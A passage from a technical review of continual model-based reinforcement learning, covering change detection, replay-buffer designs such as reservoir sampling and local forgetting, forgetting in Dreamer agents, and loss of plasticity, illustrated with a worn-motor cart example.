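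MBCD misses small changes because of how W_new is calculated. Alegre and colleagues used δ = 2 and h = 100 for their simulated robot. With those settings, crossed wires that change the cart's gain from 1.0 to −0.5 add 3 to W_new per push on average, so the agent opens a new entry after about 34 pushes. A motor that drops to half strength subtracts 1 per push on average, so the agent would almost never detect the change. It would store the weak pushes in the same entry as the full-strength ones, and its model would drift towards an average of the two.

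If the library already holds a model of the worn motor, the agent recognizes the change more easily, because each weak push adds 0.5 on average to that model's sum. With a threshold of 10, the agent switches after about 20 pushes. If the models are exact, the theory also guarantees an average of at least 22,000 pushes between false alarms. Alegre and colleagues' agent has to learn its models, so it starts testing for changes only after a warm-up period in each new regime, when its five networks mostly agree.

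The main test of MBCD used a simulated running robot. At various times the robot faced a headwind, had a joint disabled or reversed, or had to run at a new speed. The first time each condition appeared, MBCD did about as well as MBPO, a similar method that uses one model and one policy for all conditions. When old conditions returned, MBCD identified them within a few steps and immediately performed almost optimally, while MBPO had to adapt again. MBCD never created a separate model for the wind, because the wind changed the robot's movements too little, but this barely reduced the reward.

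After training on all the conditions, MBCD nearly matched an agent that had the best policy for each condition and knew immediately when conditions changed, even when this happened every 25 steps. It also earned more reward than the two adaptive methods of Nagabandi and colleagues when a different joint failed every 100 steps. Part of that lead came from MBCD's stored policies, because a version that instead planned its actions with the learned models, as those methods did, scored lower.

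A library is most useful when a few regimes keep returning and each takes a long time to learn. The model car with socks on its wheels needed about 10,000 steps to adapt. If someone put the socks on and took them off a hundred times, relearning after each change could take about a million steps. A car with a library would learn to drive with socks only once. For the cart, the benefit is tiny, because an agent that knows the family of motors can estimate a new gain in 16 pushes.

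A library of models handles gradual wear poorly. If the agent added a model each time the gain fell by 0.05, wear from 1.0 to 0.5 would add ten. Each would start without data, be used briefly, and be needed again only if the motor returned to exactly that strength. A repair would make only the original model useful again. A less sensitive test would add fewer models but would mix data from different motor strengths, as with the half-strength motor. With either test, the agent can't use what it learned at 0.80 and 0.75 to predict what happens at 0.70, which a hidden-parameter model does easily. Alegre and colleagues leave the transfer of learned policies between regimes to future work.

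### Keeping all the data in one model

A Dreamer agent can also keep old experience without sorting it by regime. In *The Effectiveness of World Models for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Kessler, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2022) trained DreamerV2 on a sequence of tasks, keeping its replay buffer from one task to the next. They wanted the agent to learn new tasks without catastrophic forgetting, which is the loss of ability on earlier tasks.

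The agent's final score averaged 0.72 out of 1 across three small grid worlds, with 750,000 steps in each. CLEAR, an established method that replays old data without a world model, scored 0.03 with the same experience and 0.64 with ten times as much. DreamerV2 lost little of what it had learned, though the results varied widely between runs.

Dreamer's buffer deletes its oldest data when full, so it eventually holds nothing from the first tasks. On harder tasks from the game NetHack, this made the agent forget some of what it had learned in them. Reservoir sampling was the best remedy. With this method, a full buffer that holds n trajectories stores the t-th one collected with probability n/t, and deletes a random old one to make room. Every trajectory so far then has the same chance of being in the buffer. Kessler and colleagues call the resulting agent Continual-Dreamer.

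Reservoir sampling still favours long tasks. When the second task lasted six times as long as the first, only about a seventh of all experience came from the first task, and the agent forgot that task. A larger buffer also reduced forgetting, but it slowed learning, and the agent then failed to solve the hardest new tasks.

Later work tries to get both benefits from the same amount of memory. *ARROW*, by Alyahya, Al Siyabi and colleagues (2026), splits DreamerV3's buffer in two. One half holds the latest experience and the other holds an even sample of everything so far, a design first described in *Augmenting Replay in World Models for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2024). Each agent learned six Atari games in turn. On a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is the score of an agent trained on that game alone, ordinary DreamerV3 lost an average of 2.26 points per game by the end, and ARROW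 lost 0.12. DreamerV3 had more to lose because it had reached higher scores on some games, so the final averages are a fairer comparison. ARROW still did better, averaging 0.55 to DreamerV3's −0.03, but it learned new games more slowly.

Alyahya and colleagues also trained the agents on all six games twice, with half the training time per visit. By the second visit to a game, DreamerV3 had lost 1.12 points on it and ARROW 0.08. This is the best evidence that stored data help when tasks return, although it comes from five runs and one order of games.

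### When the same observation has a new consequence

Old data badly impaired the walking robot but greatly helped the game-playing agents, because only the game players could tell from their observations which data applied. Pac-Man and boxing look different, so a model can learn both without contradiction. Kessler and colleagues assume that no two tasks share any states. A walking robot's joints, however, can be at the same angles and speeds under normal and doubled gravity but move differently afterwards. A model that can't tell the two cases apart can at best average them.

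Kessler and colleagues demonstrated the problem in a grid of four rooms, where they moved the goal after a million steps and changed nothing else. In nearly every run, the agent solved one version and did badly on the other.

For the cart, the three kinds of buffer give very different predictions after 150,000 healthy pushes and 90,000 weak ones, if the model can only average:

| Training data | Share from the worn motor | Predicted movement per push |
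|---|---|---|
| Everything, or an even sample of it | 38% | 0.81 |
| Half recent, half an even sample | 69% | 0.66 |
| Latest 10,000 pushes only | 100% | 0.50 |

Reservoir sampling works best when games return, but here it is as bad as keeping everything. Dreamer can do more than average, though, because its memory covers the last few movements, which reveal the motor's strength. Once the model has learned to use that information, the old data no longer mislead it and will be useful when the motor is replaced. Plain Dreamer coped with varied physics in several tests by Gospodinov and colleagues, where it trained on the variations from the start. Yang's passive agent had the same kind of memory but did not manage this in 90,000 frames, perhaps because its earlier training had never required it to tell one gravity from another. Agents with fixed weights have a similar problem with a long history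 in their context.

Discarding all the old data can fail just as badly as keeping it. *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (2022) tested DreamerV2 on a simulated arm with two targets, worth 4 and 2 points. The first target's value then fell to 1, and for a while the arm could move only in a small zone around it. The test was whether the agent would now head for the other target when it started outside that zone. It failed both with and without its old data. When it kept all the data, it continued to overestimate the first target. When its buffer was emptied at the moment of the change, it learned the new value correctly but forgot the rewards everywhere else.

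The second failure points to a risk in Yang's remedy of discarding old data. A walking robot passes through most of the positions it needs within a few strides, so new data soon replace what it discarded. But a delivery robot that spends a week in one building after a change would lose its model of all the other buildings.

In *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes*, Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues (2023) proposed deleting old data only where new data replace them. When a new sample arrives and its neighbourhood is full, the buffer deletes the oldest sample nearby instead of the oldest overall. A network trained on early random movements estimates which states are close, meaning few actions apart. With this buffer, DreamerV2 estimated the changed target's value at about 1, retained what it had learned about the other target and came close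 to the best possible return. With a large ordinary buffer, its estimate for the changed target was about 2.5. *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) addresses the same dilemma by changing the model instead of the buffer.

Local forgetting suits a local change, such as a patch of ice on part of the cart's track. A worn motor affects the whole track, so the buffer would keep wrong data from places the cart has not revisited. The Dreamer version also blanks out old rewards but still trains on the movements around them, so its model would keep learning the old motor gain. Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues tested only changes of reward, and they point out that changing dynamics would also alter which states are close together. On the cart's track, positions that used to be four pushes apart are eight apart once the motor has worn.

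### Keeping the data but losing the policy

Storing old data may not preserve the old behaviour, even when the data do no harm. Nijjer (2026), in *The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets*, trained DreamerV3 on four small grid worlds in turn and never deleted anything from the buffer. By the end of all three runs, the agent's average score on the second task had fallen below the pass mark of 0.6. The policy had deteriorated, but the world model still distinguished success from failure on that task as well as it had when the agent first learned it.

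Nijjer then froze the world model and tried to restore the lost skill using only imagination. Dreamer's usual reinforcement learning failed in all three runs, but imitation worked each time. The agent imagined many attempts, scored them with the world model and trained the policy to copy the best quarter. When the agent practised old tasks this way throughout training, it retained all four, with about 15% more computation. Copying successful episodes from the buffer also worked, but the agent then scored 0.68 on the second task instead of 0.82.

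These are small tasks with three runs each, and the agent could tell them apart by sight. Still, the result matters for robots whose old conditions return, because a model that correctly predicts the old dynamics is of little use if the policy can no longer act well in them. Storing only the policy does not solve the problem either. In a test without replay, Nijjer froze the policy while the world model went on learning a new task. The policy's score on its old task fell almost to zero because the latent states it relied on had changed meaning. A library for a Dreamer agent would therefore have to store each policy with its matching encoder and world model. MBCD avoids this problem because its policies take the robot's measurements directly as input.

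### Networks that stop learning

The case for keeping a trained network has so far assumed that it can still learn. Long training can reduce this ability, an effect called loss of plasticity. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023) shows that standard networks become much worse at learning over a sequence of thousands of image-recognition tasks. In reinforcement learning, *Fast TRAC* (Muppidi, Zhang and Yang, 2024) shows an agent whose reward in a video game declines steadily with each change to the game, even though it keeps training.

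*AltNet* (2025) states that the precise cause of plasticity loss is unknown. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists three mechanisms that do not always occur together: some neurons stop responding to any input, the weights grow very large, and the network's internal features become too alike.

The survey also describes primacy bias, in which an agent learns too much from its earliest experience. Replay buffers contribute to this because early transitions can be sampled for longer. If the agent draws one transition at random per step from all those so far, it draws transition number i about ln(T/i) times in T steps. Over a million steps, that is about 9 times for the 100th transition and 0.7 times for the 500,000th. In an experiment by Nikishin and colleagues, overtraining an agent on its first 100 steps hurt its performance for hundreds of thousands of steps.

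A common remedy is to reset some or all of the network's weights from time to time and retrain on the buffer. This keeps the data and discards the network, the opposite of Yang's approach. It works as long as the data are still correct. After a change in the dynamics, a reset network would relearn the old dynamics from the buffer, so an agent with both problems has to discard both the network and the data. Balloch notes that after a sudden change it is unclear which old weights and which old data are worth preserving.

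Loss of plasticity may even account for part of Yang's results. The paper's two descriptions of the restarted agent don't quite agree. In one passage, restarting replaced forgetting, which suggests that the old data stayed in the buffer. In another, the two agents differed only in whether they discarded the learned dynamics, which suggests that both had dropped the old data. If the old data stayed, then a new network reached 441 under doubled gravity with the same kind of mixed buffer on which the old network was stuck at 256. In that case, stale data could not be the whole explanation, and the old network may also have become slow to learn. A fourth copy that discarded both its data and its model would help to settle this.

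Resets have to come at the right time, and the best schedule depends on the environment. *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that plasticity loss is greatest very early in training, that noisy observations make it worse, and that it shrinks after each successive reset. These findings favour resetting often at first and less often later.

Muppidi and colleagues object that nobody can tune such a schedule for changes that have not happened yet. Their optimiser, TRAC, instead pulls the weights continuously towards their starting values:

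θ = θ_ref + S · (θ_base − θ_ref)

θ_base are the weights that an ordinary optimiser would choose and θ_ref are the starting weights. S is usually between 0 and 1, and TRAC sets it automatically from the recent gradients. In every environment they tried, from video games to simple control problems, agents with TRAC earned more reward over a sequence of changes than agents with the standard optimiser. They measured how quickly agents learned each new task, not how much they remembered of the old ones. Pulling weights back towards their starting point could well erase skills that the agent will need again.

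Plasticity may hardly matter for a robot that meets one change in its life, but a robot that works for years could meet hundreds. Yang tested only a single change, which is not enough to justify keeping the same network through all of them.
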